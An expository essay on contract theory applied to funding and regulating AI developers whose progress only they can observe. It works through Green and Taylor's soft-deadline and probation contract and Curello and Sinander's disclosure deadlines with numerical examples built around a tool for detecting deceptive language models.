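# Contracting with AI developers over progress that only they can observe

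## The contracting problem and its basic concepts

Contract theory is the branch of economics that studies how one party can get another to do a job when the two want different things and one of them knows more. AI development is a hard case because investors, cloud companies, public funders and regulators would like to make money or permission depend on a developer's progress in safety or capabilities, which often only the developer can observe.

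Suppose a funder pays an AI company to build a method for detecting when a language model deceives its users. The company must first find a pattern inside the model that correlates with deception, then turn that finding into a tool that works on the models people actually use. The funder can see whether the finished tool works, but when she decides each month whether to keep paying, she has only the company's word on whether it has found the pattern.

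Green and Taylor (2016) analysed a project of this kind in *Breakthroughs, Deadlines, and Self-Reported Progress*, with drug development, software and venture capital in mind rather than AI. The project needs two breakthroughs. Only the party doing the work sees the first, but everyone sees the second. Breakthroughs arrive at random at a steady average rate while that party works, and none arrives while it spends the money on something else.

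Economists call the party that pays or gives permission the principal and the party that does the work the agent. Here the agent is always the AI developer. The agent can mislead the principal in two ways. It can report progress it has not made (overclaiming), or it can withhold or delay reports of progress it has made (concealment).

### Who the principals are

The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Oliver Hart and Bengt Holmström* (2016), the background paper to that year's Nobel prize in economics, includes venture capitalists, regulators and public authorities among the principals the theory covers. These principals differ in what they want to know about an AI developer.

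An investor wants to know whether the next tranche of money will produce progress or only pay for another year of salaries. A cloud partner supplies computing power, often in return for rights to the resulting models. It also wants to know what the developer has already built, since it may have a claim on it. A public funder of safety research cares little about profit and wants a method that exists and that others can use. A regulator usually offers permission rather than money, and it wants to know whether a system is dangerous and whether the safeguards work.

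The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007) describes Baron and Myerson's 1982 model of a regulator who does not know a monopolist's production costs. The regulator wants to take back the firm's excess profits and still have it produce enough, but cannot demand so much that the firm leaves the market. Much of this structure also applies when the hidden information is about dangerous capabilities instead of production costs, although a regulator of AI worries more about harm to outsiders than about prices.

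### What a court can check

It matters a good deal who can see a piece of progress, and "the funder can't see it" covers two quite different situations.

Suppose an AI company finds a pattern in its internal experiments that seems to reveal when a model is being deceptive. At first, nobody outside the company knows about it. The company then shows the experiments to the funder's scientists and convinces them, so both sides know. If the contract promises a bonus for "a reliable internal sign of deception", the funder could still refuse to pay, even though it is privately convinced. An arbitrator would hear two sets of experts disagree about what "reliable" means and might have no way to decide. Progress that both parties observe can therefore still be unverifiable, meaning that neither can prove it to a court or arbitrator. By contrast, if the contract names a test for the finished tool and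 an outside laboratory runs it, the result is verifiable and payment can depend on it directly.

Research often raises this problem. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences gives the example of a researcher developing a new technology for a company. The parties may be unable to specify the innovation in advance or to prove its quality or its effect on profits afterwards. For facts that both sides know, theorists have proposed asking each side to report them and making payments depend on both reports. Oliver Hart and John Moore showed in 1988 that such schemes cannot in general achieve the ideal result if the parties are free to renegotiate later, and the Academy notes that real contracts do not use them. Real contracts instead assign ownership and decision rights, so that someone has authority to decide when the contract gives no useful guidance.

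Green and Taylor study the harder case, in which the principal does not observe the halfway point. They say she might not observe it because she lacks the technical skill to judge it or because substantiating it would cost too much. Both reasons apply to a funder of AI safety work.

### Hidden action, hidden information and what they cost

The company's effort is a hidden action. The funder pays for a search for signs of deception, but the company may put its researchers and computing time into a more profitable product instead. This is diversion, the use of the principal's resources for the agent's own ends. It can be less obvious than theft, as when a scientist spends his grant on a pet project that the grant does not authorise, an example Green and Taylor mention. An agent can hide more than laziness or diversion. In the model of *Optimal Project Management* (2026), the agent also secretly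 chooses between a risky and a safe way of working, and the best contract tolerates extra risk while the project is far from completion.

*An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) gives a numerical example of hidden action that we can relabel to fit the second step of our case. The company chooses its level of effort, and the funder sees only the resulting tool. Idling costs the company nothing and produces nothing. Moderate effort costs it 1 and is equally likely to produce a weak tool worth 1 to the funder or a strong tool worth 7. Full effort costs it 2 and raises the chance of the strong tool to five in six.

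If the funder pays 1 for a weak tool and 3 for a strong one, the company expects a net gain of 1 from moderate effort and only 2/3 from full effort, so it makes a moderate effort and she is left with 2. If she pays nothing for the weak tool and 3 for the strong one, the company expects a net gain of 1/2 from either level of effort. By convention, an indifferent agent does what the principal prefers, so the company makes a full effort and the funder keeps 3.5. (A slightly larger payment for the strong tool would make the company strictly prefer full effort.) This contract is incentive-compatible, meaning that the company does best for itself by doing what the funder wants.

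Economists call the remaining 1/2 an information rent, which is what a principal must leave an agent because the agent knows or does something the principal cannot see. If the funder could watch the company work, she would pay exactly 2 for full effort and keep 4. Because she can't, she has to pay the company half a unit more than its costs.

She could eliminate the rent by selling the project to the company for 4 at the start and letting it keep the full value of whatever it builds. The company would then choose full effort because it keeps all the gains, and on average it would just break even. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences sets out this solution for an agent that is indifferent to risk and has enough money. But the company must have the 4 in advance, and one time in six it ends up with a weak tool worth 1. Limited liability rules out such a sale. It limits how much the agent can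 be made to lose, and in the basic models the agent can never owe the principal anything. Dütting and colleagues require every payment to be zero or more, and Green and Taylor likewise give their agent no funds of his own. Much of the analysis depends on this assumption, which suits a small laboratory living on grants better than a company with billions in the bank.

Besides the problem of effort, the first step of the project adds hidden information, because only the company knows whether it has found the pattern. The funder therefore has to pay for both effort and truthful reports, which are separate problems with largely separate literatures. A company that has found nothing can claim to have found the pattern and collect her money until the final deadline. To keep it honest, she must make reporting "not yet" worth at least as much to the company as that lie. The more time she allows after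 a truthful company reports finding the pattern, the more a liar could collect, and so the more she must give a company that admits it has found nothing.

The last concept is commitment, the ability to bind oneself to a threat or promise that one may later regret. Suppose the funder announces that she will stop paying after eighteen months without the pattern. When that time comes, the company says it is close, and she cannot recover the money already spent. If the project still looks worth finishing, she will be tempted to keep paying, and a company that foresees this has little reason to fear the deadline. Green and Taylor assume that the principal can bind herself completely. In their model, the project is worth continuing at every date as long as the agent works, so the principal must be willing to terminate it even though doing so always destroys value.

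The principal's promises to the agent must also be binding. A regulator may in good faith invite developers to report worrying capabilities, then later use the reports to justify tougher rules. Economists call a version of this the ratchet effect. A firm that shows how well it can perform faces stricter terms next time, so it learns not to show it.

### The revelation principle

A contract can combine quarterly presentations, demonstrations, bonuses, penalties for late reports, and many other terms. The revelation principle, a result from the 1970s, narrows the search for the best one. It states that if an arrangement produces some outcome when everyone acts in their own interest, the principal can produce the same outcome by asking the agent directly for its private information, under terms that make the truth its best answer.

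Suppose the funder runs an elaborate system of quarterly presentations. A company that has found the pattern does best by giving an ambitious presentation, and one that has not does best by giving a cautious one. The two presentations lead to different terms. The funder could instead ask, "Have you found the pattern?" and bind herself to answer "yes" with the terms that followed the ambitious presentation and "no" with the terms that followed the cautious one. Each company faces the same choice of terms as before, so a company that has the pattern says "yes" and a company without it says "no". The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences credits Roger Myerson with the most general version of this result, which also covers hidden actions and projects with several stages, and so covers the funder's problem.

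Under this principle, truthful answers may still be expensive for the funder, because the terms that reward them may include large rents for the company. The principle also requires the funder to commit. The company answers truthfully because she will use the answer exactly as she said she would, and if she is free to use it against the company, the argument fails. Asking may also be useless, since the best contract may give the same terms after "yes" and "no".

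Green and Taylor found that asking the agent to report progress helps in the two-step project. Their contract uses a soft deadline, a date after which a project without reported progress may be ended at random, and it does better than any contract that ignores the agent's reports. Funders already do something a little like this. Green and Taylor quote the ALS Association, an American medical charity, which makes payments after the first year of a multi-year grant conditional on satisfactory annual progress reports.

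### Two lies about two kinds of progress

Whether a developer prefers to overstate or conceal its progress depends on the kind of progress and the consequences of reporting it.

| | Safety progress | Capability progress |
|---|---|---|
| **Overclaimed** | Wins funding, or permission to deploy a system | Attracts investors, or triggers a payment tied to the capability |
| **Concealed** | Keeps a finished result in reserve for the next deadline, or avoids having to adopt a costly safeguard | Avoids restrictions, or the loss of rights to a partner or regulator |

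Overclaiming safety is the familiar kind of fraud. As evidence that sponsors find false progress hard to detect, Green and Taylor cite Diederik Stapel, a social psychologist, and Anil Potti, a cancer researcher, who both falsified data for years before their universities and funders noticed. They also cite a 2006 survey of software practitioners in which 86% said they had come across false reports, most often in estimates and status reports. That figure includes anyone who had seen even one false report, so it doesn't measure how common such reports are. It is even weaker evidence about concealment, because a developer that keeps quiet makes no claim that others could find to be false.

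A company may conceal safety progress if reporting the pattern would start the countdown to a final deadline, because staying silent gives it more time for the second step. Green and Taylor therefore impose two separate conditions on an honest contract: an agent must not gain by claiming a breakthrough it hasn't made, or by concealing one it has.

The capability column is the less stable one, because the developer's motive can reverse with the terms of a deal. Consider a developer whose new model can carry out long research projects without help. If a regulator restricts models with that ability, the developer has reason to play it down. If an investor has promised another billion once a model reaches that ability, the same developer has reason to announce it early, perhaps before the model fully has it. The AGI clause between Microsoft and OpenAI, which tied some of Microsoft's rights to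 whether OpenAI had reached artificial general intelligence, gave OpenAI something to gain from claiming great capability. Whether a developer has reason to understate or exaggerate what its models can do therefore depends on the contract, and often on more than one, since a developer may owe reports to both an investor who pays for capability and a regulator who restricts it. If both read the same statement, the developer cannot exaggerate capability to the investor while understating it to the regulator.

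### Assertion and proof

A company that has found nothing can claim without evidence that the pattern exists just as easily as a company that has found it. Economists call such a claim cheap talk. If the funder merely listens and then does whatever seems best to her, a company that always wants more money will always say "yes", and she will learn nothing from the answer.

A contract can make the company's statement informative without making it any easier to check. A court can verify that the company sent a letter saying it has found the pattern, even though it cannot verify that the company has found it. The funder can therefore attach consequences to the letter. For instance, a "yes" could trigger a short final deadline, which is worth more to a company that really is halfway there than to one that is not. In Green and Taylor's model, unverifiable reports carry information because the contract's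 terms lead these two kinds of company to report differently, so the funder does not have to decide whether to believe them.

Some disclosures include their own proof. If the company can hand over the pattern in a form that the funder's own scientists can test, a company without the pattern can't falsely claim to have it, but a company that has it can still conceal it. Similarly, a company can demonstrate what its best model does, but no demonstration will establish that it has no better model on its servers. Silence from a developer that could prove good news is suspicious if the developer would profit from proving it, but a regulator can infer very little from silence if the news would bring restrictions.

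So it matters whether the developer wants to disclose its progress. Green and Taylor remark that their results would still hold if only the agent saw that the project was complete, provided that he could prove it, because their contract pays him for success and so gives him no reason to hide it. A developer that has just found a dangerous capability in its own model may have reason to hide it, so a contract would have to give the developer a reason to disclose it.

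## How soft deadlines reward honest reports of progress

Much of the contract that gets the company to report honestly is there to solve a more ordinary problem, which is that the company is tempted to divert money even when there is nothing to report. It is easiest to solve that problem first for a project with a single breakthrough that everyone can see, and then add a breakthrough that only the company can see.

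### One visible breakthrough

Suppose the company already has the pattern and only has to build the tool. Green and Taylor describe a project like this with four numbers:

- λ is the rate at which success arrives while the company works. Success takes 1/λ years on average, and past work brings it no closer.
- c is what the project costs the funder per year.
- Π is what the finished tool is worth to her.
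- φ is what the company gains per year if it diverts the money, in which case success cannot arrive. It is never more than c. If φ is half of c, each dollar diverted is worth fifty cents to the company.

Neither side discounts the future or minds risk, and the company has no money of its own.

A year of honest work brings the funder λΠ on average and costs her c, so the project is worth doing whenever λΠ is greater than c. This comparison doesn't change from year to year, so a funder who could do the research herself would continue until she succeeded, without a deadline. A funder who hires a company needs a deadline only because the company might divert her money.

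Consider the company's choice in a single week. If it diverts, it gets a week's worth of φ for certain. If it works, it has a small chance of success, which brings a reward R. But success also ends the project, so the company gives up whatever it expected to get from the rest of the contract, which we can call U. It is willing to work only if

λ(R − U) ≥ φ, or equivalently R ≥ U + φ/λ.

Success must therefore leave the company at least φ/λ better off than if the project continued. If diversion is worth $0.5 billion a year and success takes a year on average, the minimum bonus is $0.5 billion. The funder has no reason to pay more, because she would do better to spend the extra money on a longer deadline.

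At exactly this bonus the company gains as much from working as from diverting. That makes U easy to calculate, since we can pretend that the company diverts for all the time it has left. If the deadline is T, then U at date t is φ(T − t), and the reward for success at date t is

R(t) = φ(1/λ + T − t).

The reward falls steadily as the deadline approaches. A company that succeeds early gives up more months in which it could have diverted money, so the funder has to pay it more. Impatience doesn't explain the decline, since the model assumes none.

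She now has to choose the deadline. The company expects to gain φT over the whole contract, because it could get that much by diverting from the first day to the last. The chance of success by date T is 1 − e^(−λT), and each success costs c/λ on average, so the funder expects

(1 − e^(−λT))(Π − c/λ) − φT.

Lengthening the deadline by a day helps her only if the company has not succeeded by then, but it raises the company's rent for certain. The gain and the cost balance at

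T* = (1/λ) ln((λΠ − c)/φ).

If λΠ − c is no greater than φ, no deadline is worth offering. The funder then turns down the project, even though it would be worth doing if she could trust the company.

Suppose success arrives once a year on average (λ = 1), the project costs $1 billion a year, and the tool is worth $6 billion. If φ is 0.5, the best deadline is ln 10, or 2.30 years. The reward starts at $1.65 billion and falls to $0.5 billion by the deadline. The company has a 90% chance of succeeding in time. The funder expects to gain $3.35 billion and the company $1.15 billion, for a total of $4.5 billion. A funder who did the work herself would expect $5 billion. The total is $0.5 billion lower under the contract because the deadline ends one good project in ten before it succeeds. The deadline gets longer as φ gets smaller, and there would be no deadline if the company had nothing to gain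 from diversion.

### A first breakthrough that only the company sees

Now the company has to find the pattern before it can build the tool. Green and Taylor give both stages the same λ, c and φ. The pattern is worth nothing to the funder without the tool.

She could keep the earlier kind of contract, with one deadline and a reward that depends only on when the tool is finished. Green and Taylor call this a simple contract. Its weakness appears near the end. A company that still has no pattern when Δ years remain needs two breakthroughs in that time, and the chance of getting both is

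1 − e^(−λΔ)(1 + λΔ).

For short periods, the chance of success is roughly (λΔ)²/2. Halving the time left cuts that chance to about a quarter but only halves what the company can divert. However large the reward, a company without the pattern would eventually rather divert.

With the same numbers as before, a company with a year left and no pattern has a 26% chance of finishing. It would need a reward of $1.9 billion to gain as much from a year of work as from a year of diversion. With six months left, the chance falls to 9% and the required reward rises to $2.8 billion. With one month left, the chance is about one in 300 and the required reward is nearly $13 billion, more than twice what the tool is worth. Green and Taylor say such an agent will "run out of steam". A company that already has the pattern needs only one more breakthrough, so its chance of success shrinks only in proportion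 to the time left, and it can be worth paying to the end.

If the funder could see the pattern, she would stop paying any company that had not found it by the date when such companies give up. Green and Taylor report that in a 2015 working paper they solved the case where everyone sees the first breakthrough, and that the best contract in that case is much like this, with an added deadline for the first stage.

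That deadline fails when she has to ask the company whether it has found the pattern. If she ends funding today after a "no" and in six months after a "yes", a company that has found nothing will say "yes" and divert money for six months.

However, the funder can offer the company $250 million to admit it has found nothing, and then end the project. Diverting the funding for six months is worth the same amount to the company, so it is indifferent between confessing and lying. The funder spends $250 million instead of the $500 million that another six months would have cost. She gives up no chance of success, because the company was going to stop working anyway. A company that has the pattern still prefers to say "yes" and finish the tool.

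This arrangement improves on the single deadline, but it is wasteful because she pays the company to leave, and a project still worth finishing is certain to end. Green and Taylor's optimal contract gives the company the same expected gain in a form that keeps it working.

### The soft deadline, probation and the clock

Under the optimal contract, the funder guarantees the money until a soft deadline, S, and asks no questions before then. If the company finishes the tool before S, she pays it a reward that depends only on when it finishes. If it has not finished by S, she asks whether it has found the pattern.

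If the company answers "yes", it gets a fixed further period, D, to finish the tool. The end of that period is a hard deadline, when an unfinished project ends for certain. If the company answers "no", probation begins. The funder keeps paying but cancels the project at random, at a constant rate σ. If the company reports the pattern while on probation, it no longer faces this risk and gets the same period D to finish.

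Green and Taylor describe this as a long clock set to S + D years. The clock stops if the developer reports no progress at the soft deadline, and starts again if the developer later reports progress. The funder can secretly draw a cancellation date at the start of probation and keep to it, instead of deciding at random every day whether to cancel.

Deciding at random whether to end the project can be efficient, because of the same arithmetic that makes a company without the pattern give up. If the company gets six months for certain, it has a 9.0% chance of making both breakthroughs. Suppose the funder instead tosses a coin and gives it either a full year or nothing. A full year would give it a 26.4% chance, so the coin toss gives it half that, or 13.2%. The company gets six months of funding on average in either case, so it could divert the same amount on average, but it finishes the project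 more often with the coin toss.

A company that needs only one breakthrough, by contrast, does better with six months for certain, which gives it a 39% chance, than with the coin toss, which gives it 32%. The one-stage contract therefore has no lottery, and there is none after a company reports that it has the pattern.

The funder would like to make D long, because a company that really has the pattern would then be more likely to finish the tool. But a company must not gain more from falsely claiming to have the pattern than from an honest "no", a condition Green and Taylor call the no-false-progress constraint. A company that lies can divert money for the whole period D and collect φD, so D can be at most the value of an honest "no" divided by φ. The funder sets D at this limit.

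If a company on probation finds nothing, she cancels after 1/σ years on average. A company that diverted the money throughout would expect to collect φ/σ. The contract sets σ equal to 1/D, so the average time before cancellation is D years, the same length as the clock that follows a "yes". A company with nothing to show can therefore divert money for D years if it lies, or for an average of D years if it tells the truth, so it gains nothing by lying.

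The same constraint affects how the funder rewards the first breakthrough. Finding the pattern has to make the company better off by φ/λ, for the same reason as in the one-stage project. The funder has to provide this gain by raising the reward for the finished tool, because she can't give extra time to a truthful company without also giving it to a liar. A company that is diverting money will never collect that reward, so raising it does not make lying more attractive.

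### Why each company tells the truth

A company that reaches the soft deadline without the pattern gets φ/σ from an honest "no" and φD from a false "yes" followed by diversion. These amounts are equal, so the company is indifferent, and by the usual convention we assume it reports honestly.

The company could also lie and then work hard, hoping to make the lie true. This does no better, because the false report starts the clock for building the tool. If the company finds the pattern three months later, it has three months less to build the tool, so finding the pattern would improve its prospects by less than φ/λ, too little to make work more attractive than diversion. On probation the clock doesn't run, so a company that finds the pattern after three months still gets the full period D. Its prospects improve by exactly φ/λ, which is just enough to keep it working.

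For a company that has the pattern, reporting it is worth φD + φ/λ. If the company conceals the pattern, it goes on probation, where the contract pays nothing for a finished tool until the company has reported the first breakthrough. Working on the tool in secret is therefore pointless, and the best the company can do is divert money until the funder cancels. That is worth φD on average, which is φ/λ less than reporting. Waiting a month before reporting doesn't help either. The terms of probation never change, so if a month's delay were worthwhile now, it would be worthwhile again next month, and the company would never report.

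A company that has the pattern therefore strictly prefers to say "yes", but a company that doesn't is indifferent between admitting it and lying. Outside the model, a company without the pattern that disliked risk even slightly would lie, because a false "yes" gives it a certain period of funding, while probation gives it an uncertain period with the same average length. The funder could restore honesty by making D a little shorter, but then fewer of the companies that really had the pattern would finish in time.

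### The contract in numbers

The funder has two dates to choose. The time allowed after a report, D, is the solution to

(λD + 2)e^(−λD) = (λΠ − 2c)/(λΠ − c).

This marks the point at which she no longer gains by letting the clock run down for a company without the pattern, and does better to stop it and take the risk of cancelling. φ does not appear in the equation. A company that is more tempted to divert money gets the same amount of time to finish, and what changes is the soft deadline. The funder chooses S to maximise

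(Π − 2c/λ)[1 − ((λS + 2)/(λD + 2))e^(−λS)] − φ(S + D).

The first part is the value the project creates. The second is the company's rent, which is again φ times the length of the whole clock.

With λ = 1, c = 1, Π = 6 and φ = 0.5, the soft deadline comes after 1.90 years. There is a 57% chance that the company has finished the tool by then, in which case the funder never needs to ask about its progress. There is a 28% chance that it has found the pattern but not finished the tool, in which case it reports this and gets 1.47 years to finish. In the remaining 15% of cases it has found nothing and goes on probation, during which the funder cancels at a rate of 0.68 a year, or about 5.5% in any month. A company on probation has a 59% chance of finding the pattern before the funder cancels. If it does, it has a 77% chance of finishing the tool.

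The table compares this with a case in which the company values a diverted dollar at a full dollar, which makes diversion twice as tempting. Amounts are in billions of dollars.

| | φ = 0.5 | φ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Soft deadline | 1.90 years | 0.63 years |
| Time to finish after reporting the pattern | 1.47 years | 1.47 years |
| Cancellation rate on probation | 0.68 a year | 0.68 a year |
| Chance of reaching the soft deadline without the pattern | 15% | 53% |
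| Chance that the company finishes the tool | 85% | 63% |
| Company's expected gain | 1.68 | 2.10 |
| Funder's expected gain | 1.64 | 0.29 |
| Funder's expected gain if neither side can see the pattern | 1.60 | 0.15 |

The 85% does not match the expression in square brackets above, which comes to 0.83. Green and Taylor's working paper describes that expression as the probability that the project is completed, but it is the share of the project's full value ($4 billion here) that the contract preserves. The share is lower than the probability because in about 9% of cases the company finds the pattern but runs out of time to build the tool, so the funder has paid for half a project and has nothing to use. The mislabelling does not affect the optimal contract or either side's payoff.

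When φ is 1, the funder guarantees less than eight months of funding, and more than half of all projects go on probation. She keeps only $0.29 billion of a project that would be worth $4 billion if she could do it herself. A slightly less valuable project would get no funding. With these costs, any tool worth more than $2 billion is worth developing, but the funder will only start if it is worth more than about $3.9 billion when φ is 0.5, or $5.5 billion when φ is 1. If the project instead needed a single visible breakthrough that took two years on average, the thresholds would be $3 billion and $4 billion, because she would not have to pay for an honest answer about the pattern.

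These figures assume that the funder makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer. Green and Taylor show that if the company has more bargaining power, an efficient contract has the same form and the same D, but a later soft deadline. When φ is 0.5, the latest soft deadline the funder would accept is about 6.5 years. Green and Taylor expect longer horizons and more completed projects where people with the necessary skills are scarce.

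### When neither side can see the first breakthrough

The funder pays a lot for honest reports, so she might wonder whether she would be better off if the company had no private knowledge of its progress. This could happen if neither side can tell a real sign of deception from a statistical accident until somebody has built a working tool, or if she could organise the research so that the team never learns how far it has got.

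The company's ignorance has one advantage for her. If the company doesn't know whether it has the pattern, it doesn't know when it has run out of time. As the deadline approaches, it still thinks it may be one breakthrough away, so she can keep it working to the end with a single deadline and a suitable reward, and this simple contract is the best available.

The drawback is that the funder can no longer cancel selectively. Random cancellation works in the soft-deadline contract because it threatens only companies that have not reported the pattern. If nobody knows which projects are halfway there, random cancellation would also end some that are. Green and Taylor (2016) prove in *Online Appendix for Breakthroughs, Deadlines, and Self-Reported Progress* that this drawback always outweighs the advantage. For any given amount that the company expects to gain, the funder does better when the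 company can see its own progress and report it.

When φ is 0.5, the best single deadline in the example is 3.50 years, and the funder expects $1.60 billion with it, compared with $1.64 billion with reports. Reports therefore gain her only about $40 million, which the cost of a modest amount of paperwork could cancel. When φ is 1, she expects $0.15 billion without reports and $0.29 billion with them, so reports almost double her gain. In these two cases, at least, reports are worth more when diversion is the more serious problem.

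When φ is 1, the funder keeps more money under the contract with reports than when neither side can see the pattern, because the company's rent falls from $2.40 billion to $2.10 billion. The company also finishes less often, 63% of the time instead of 69%. A public funder who cares more about having the tool than about saving money could set a later soft deadline, so that the company still received $2.40 billion. The company would then finish 70% of the time and the funder would keep $0.27 billion, so she would do better on both counts than she could without reports.

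Green and Taylor conclude from this result that a funder should split a project into two stages even if only the agent can tell when the first is over. They also find that the funder gains from making reports slightly costly to submit and from making the first stage somewhat harder than the second.

### Keeping the threat of cancellation

All of this depends on the funder carrying out her threat to cancel. When φ is 0.5 and the company is on probation, the project is still worth $0.96 billion to her as long as the company believes she might cancel. When her secret date arrives, she has to cancel and give up that value, even though she has no more evidence against the company than she had the day before.

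Random cancellation isn't limited to projects with exactly two breakthroughs. *Setbacks, Shutdowns, and Overruns* (Feng, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) also finds a soft deadline and random cancellation in a model where a contractor can invent setbacks or delay reporting real ones. A draft of that paper adds that a sponsor who cannot commit to randomise gives the contractor more time instead. By contrast, in the basic model of *Optimal Project Management*, where everyone can watch the project advance, a series of short-term contracts works as well as a long one, and neither side has to make a long-term commitment. That model also lets the agent borrow and save freely, so we can't attribute the whole difference to visible progress.

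Green and Taylor know of no funder that openly announces random cancellation, but they consider rules that are vague about the consequences of late reports closer to soft deadlines than to hard ones. For example, the US National Institutes of Health warns that a grantee whose report is extremely late risks losing some funding. Such rules only partly fit the model, which requires the funder to commit to a penalty. A grantee under a vague rule does face an uncertain penalty, but the funder remains free to impose none.

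### The success that everyone can see

The company is paid only when the tool exists, so reporting that it has found the pattern earns it no money directly. The report instead changes how long the funding lasts and what a finished tool will earn. Green and Taylor identify a key difference between their model and earlier work on private information that persists over time, which is that final success in their model is public and enforceable. Because it is, the funder can separate a company with the pattern from one without it.

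The reward schedule in their theorem does not quite support their remark that the company would willingly reveal a success that only it could see. When φ is 0.5, the company earns $1.73 billion for a tool finished just before the soft deadline, but $2.07 billion for one finished just after it has reported the pattern at the soft deadline. A company that could hide a finished tool for a few days would therefore do better to report only the pattern at the deadline and reveal the tool afterwards. It could not do this if the funder could see for herself when the tool was finished.

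A more serious problem arises if nobody can verify whether the tool works. An extra year of funding is worth φ in diverted money to any company, with or without the pattern. A company with the pattern values the clock more only because it is more likely to build a tool that earns the reward. If a tool that did not work could earn the same reward, a company that had found nothing would also say "yes".

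## How to get a concealed breakthrough disclosed

In Green and Taylor's model, the company wants to finish the tool because it gets paid for finishing. But a company can also make a breakthrough that it would rather hide. Suppose its tool for detecting deception works, but only when an outside inspector runs it and has the power to halt the company's models. A regulator who knew about the tool would insist on its use, and the company would lose control of its own models. So the company says nothing, and nobody benefits from the tool.

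*Screening for breakthroughs* (Curello and Sinander, 2025) shows how a principal can get an agent to disclose a breakthrough like this promptly. Curello and Sinander's examples include a manager who hides a subordinate's new skills to avoid losing her, and a firm that discovers a cleaner but more expensive way to produce its goods. They leave out the problem of getting the agent to work hard, but report that adding it would not change their results.

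### What the breakthrough makes possible

Before the breakthrough, for each level of benefit u that the regulator might give the company, there is a best result she can achieve for the public. These results form a curve, F₀, called the utility possibility frontier. The breakthrough replaces F₀ with a new frontier, F₁, which is never lower, because the regulator can always leave the tool unused.

Each frontier has a peak, the outcome the regulator would choose if it were entirely up to her. The company gets u₀ at the old peak and u₁ at the new one. There is a conflict of interest because u₁ is smaller than u₀. Otherwise, the regulator could choose the old peak before the breakthrough and the new one after it, and the company would disclose the breakthrough without any special reward.

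In Curello and Sinander's simplest example, a worker produces v₀ on her team until she acquires a skill that would let her produce more, v₁, somewhere else. Her manager cares only about keeping her. We can put the company in the manager's place and its model in the worker's. Full freedom to run the model is worth 1 to the company, and losing the model leaves it with 0. While the company runs the model, the public gets v₀. Before the tool exists, taking the model away gets the public nothing, because nobody else can run it safely. Once the tool exists, an inspector can run the model in hospitals and power stations, where it is worth v₁. The regulator can also divide control between the company and the inspector, so u is the company's share. Both frontiers are then straight lines:

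F₀(u) = v₀u and F₁(u) = v₀u + v₁(1 − u).

The old line rises to its peak at u = 1, where the company has full freedom, and the new line falls from its peak at u = 0, where the company has none. Suppose v₀ is 1 and v₁ is 2, with all these amounts in billions of dollars a year.

### Why silence and disclosure should be worth the same

The regulator has to commit in advance to how much freedom the company has at each date if it has disclosed nothing, and how much it keeps if it discloses at that date. Disclosure must be worth at least as much to the company as silence. Curello and Sinander prove that under the best terms the two are worth exactly the same at every date.

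If a company strictly prefers to disclose, the regulator can reduce its reward somewhat and still get disclosure. She should do so in our example, where she would like to leave the company nothing. But if u₁ is above zero, she should not reduce the reward below u₁, because that would hurt her as well as the company. For instance, the inspector might need the company's engineers, who might leave if the company had no control at all.

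The proof instead compares disclosing this month with disclosing next month. Waiting gives the company a month of its present freedom and then next month's reward. If disclosing now is strictly better, this month's reward must be larger than a weighted average of those two amounts. So either this month's reward is above u₁, and the regulator gains by lowering it a little, or at least one of the other two amounts is below u₁, and she gains by raising it a little. The company still discloses at once if the change is small enough, so the original terms can't have been the best.

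This simplifies the regulator's problem a good deal, because once she has decided how to treat a company that stays silent, she also knows what to give a company that discloses.

### A five-year deadline

Suppose the regulator gives a silent company full freedom until a deadline T and none after it. Both sides discount the future at a rate r, and we can express the company's prospects as a share of full freedom for ever. At date t, silence is worth

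1 − e^(−r(T − t)),

and disclosure has to leave the company the same amount. If T is 5 years and r is 0.2, disclosure must leave it 0.63 on the first day, 0.45 after two years, 0.18 after four years and nothing at the deadline.

Curello and Sinander show that when the old frontier is a straight line up to its peak, as it is here, the regulator should always use a deadline of this kind. For any other scheme, some deadline does at least as well no matter when the breakthrough arrives, and strictly better for some arrival dates. After the deadline, the company gets a fixed amount u*, the amount at which the two frontiers are furthest apart. In our example, u* is zero.

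Giving the company its freedom early lets the regulator offer less for a later disclosure. Suppose one company has half its freedom for ever, and another has full freedom for about three and a half years and none afterwards. On the first day, both prospects are worth 0.5. If neither company ever finds the tool, the regulator does equally well from both, because on a straight line her benefit is proportional to the company's. After two years, the first company's prospect is still worth 0.5, but the second has only a year and a half of freedom left, worth 0.25. If the second company finds the tool then, the regulator can get it disclosed by offering half as much as she would have to offer the first.

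She still has to choose the deadline. Suppose she sets it a day later. If the company has already disclosed the tool, she must leave it the equivalent of an extra day of freedom, and the public gets v₀ that day instead of v₁. If the company has found nothing, the public gets v₀ instead of nothing. The expected gain and loss balance when the chance that the company has found the tool by the deadline equals v₀/v₁. Here that ratio is one half, so a five-year deadline is best if the tool is as likely as not to arrive within five years. If the tool raised the model's value to 4 instead of 2, the ratio would be a quarter, and with the same constant arrival rate the best deadline would be 2.1 years.

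With v₁ at 2 and a constant arrival rate, a regulator who could see the tool for herself would get the equivalent of $1.41 billion a year for the public. With the best deadline she gets $1.15 billion, and with no deadline she gets $1 billion. So the deadline recovers a little over a third of what the public would otherwise lose to the company's secrecy.

Like the funder's threat of random cancellation, the deadline works only if the regulator will enforce it at a loss. A company that has reported nothing after five years really has found nothing, but the regulator must still take away a model worth $1 billion a year to the public and leave it idle until the company finds the tool.

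Unemployment insurance works similarly. The state cannot see when a worker receives a job offer, and Curello and Sinander point out that Germany and France pay a generous benefit until a fixed date and a low one afterwards. Both countries set a later deadline for workers over about 50 and extended deadlines in the 2020 recession. This fits the model, in which the deadline should be later when the breakthrough is likely to take longer. An AI company would therefore gain by persuading the regulator that the tool was a long way off.

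### What could serve as the payment

A company that discloses after two years has to keep 0.45 of the value of permanent full freedom. If full freedom is worth $1 billion a year to the company, that share has a present value of about $2.3 billion at a 20% discount rate, the same as three years of full freedom.

The regulator could reward disclosure by giving the company a three-year transition period before the inspector takes over. This is easy to promise, but she gains nothing from learning about the tool early, because the inspector takes over in year 5, just as he would if the company waited until the deadline to disclose it.

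She could instead guarantee the company continued access to 45% of the model's working time and give the inspector the rest immediately. With our straight-line frontiers, each side values this exactly as much as the transition period. Curello and Sinander show that a steady amount is best for the principal when the new frontier is curved. It would be curved if the company had a few uses that it valued highly and the public hardly noticed. The company could keep those uses permanently, and the public would have the inspector's services three years sooner.

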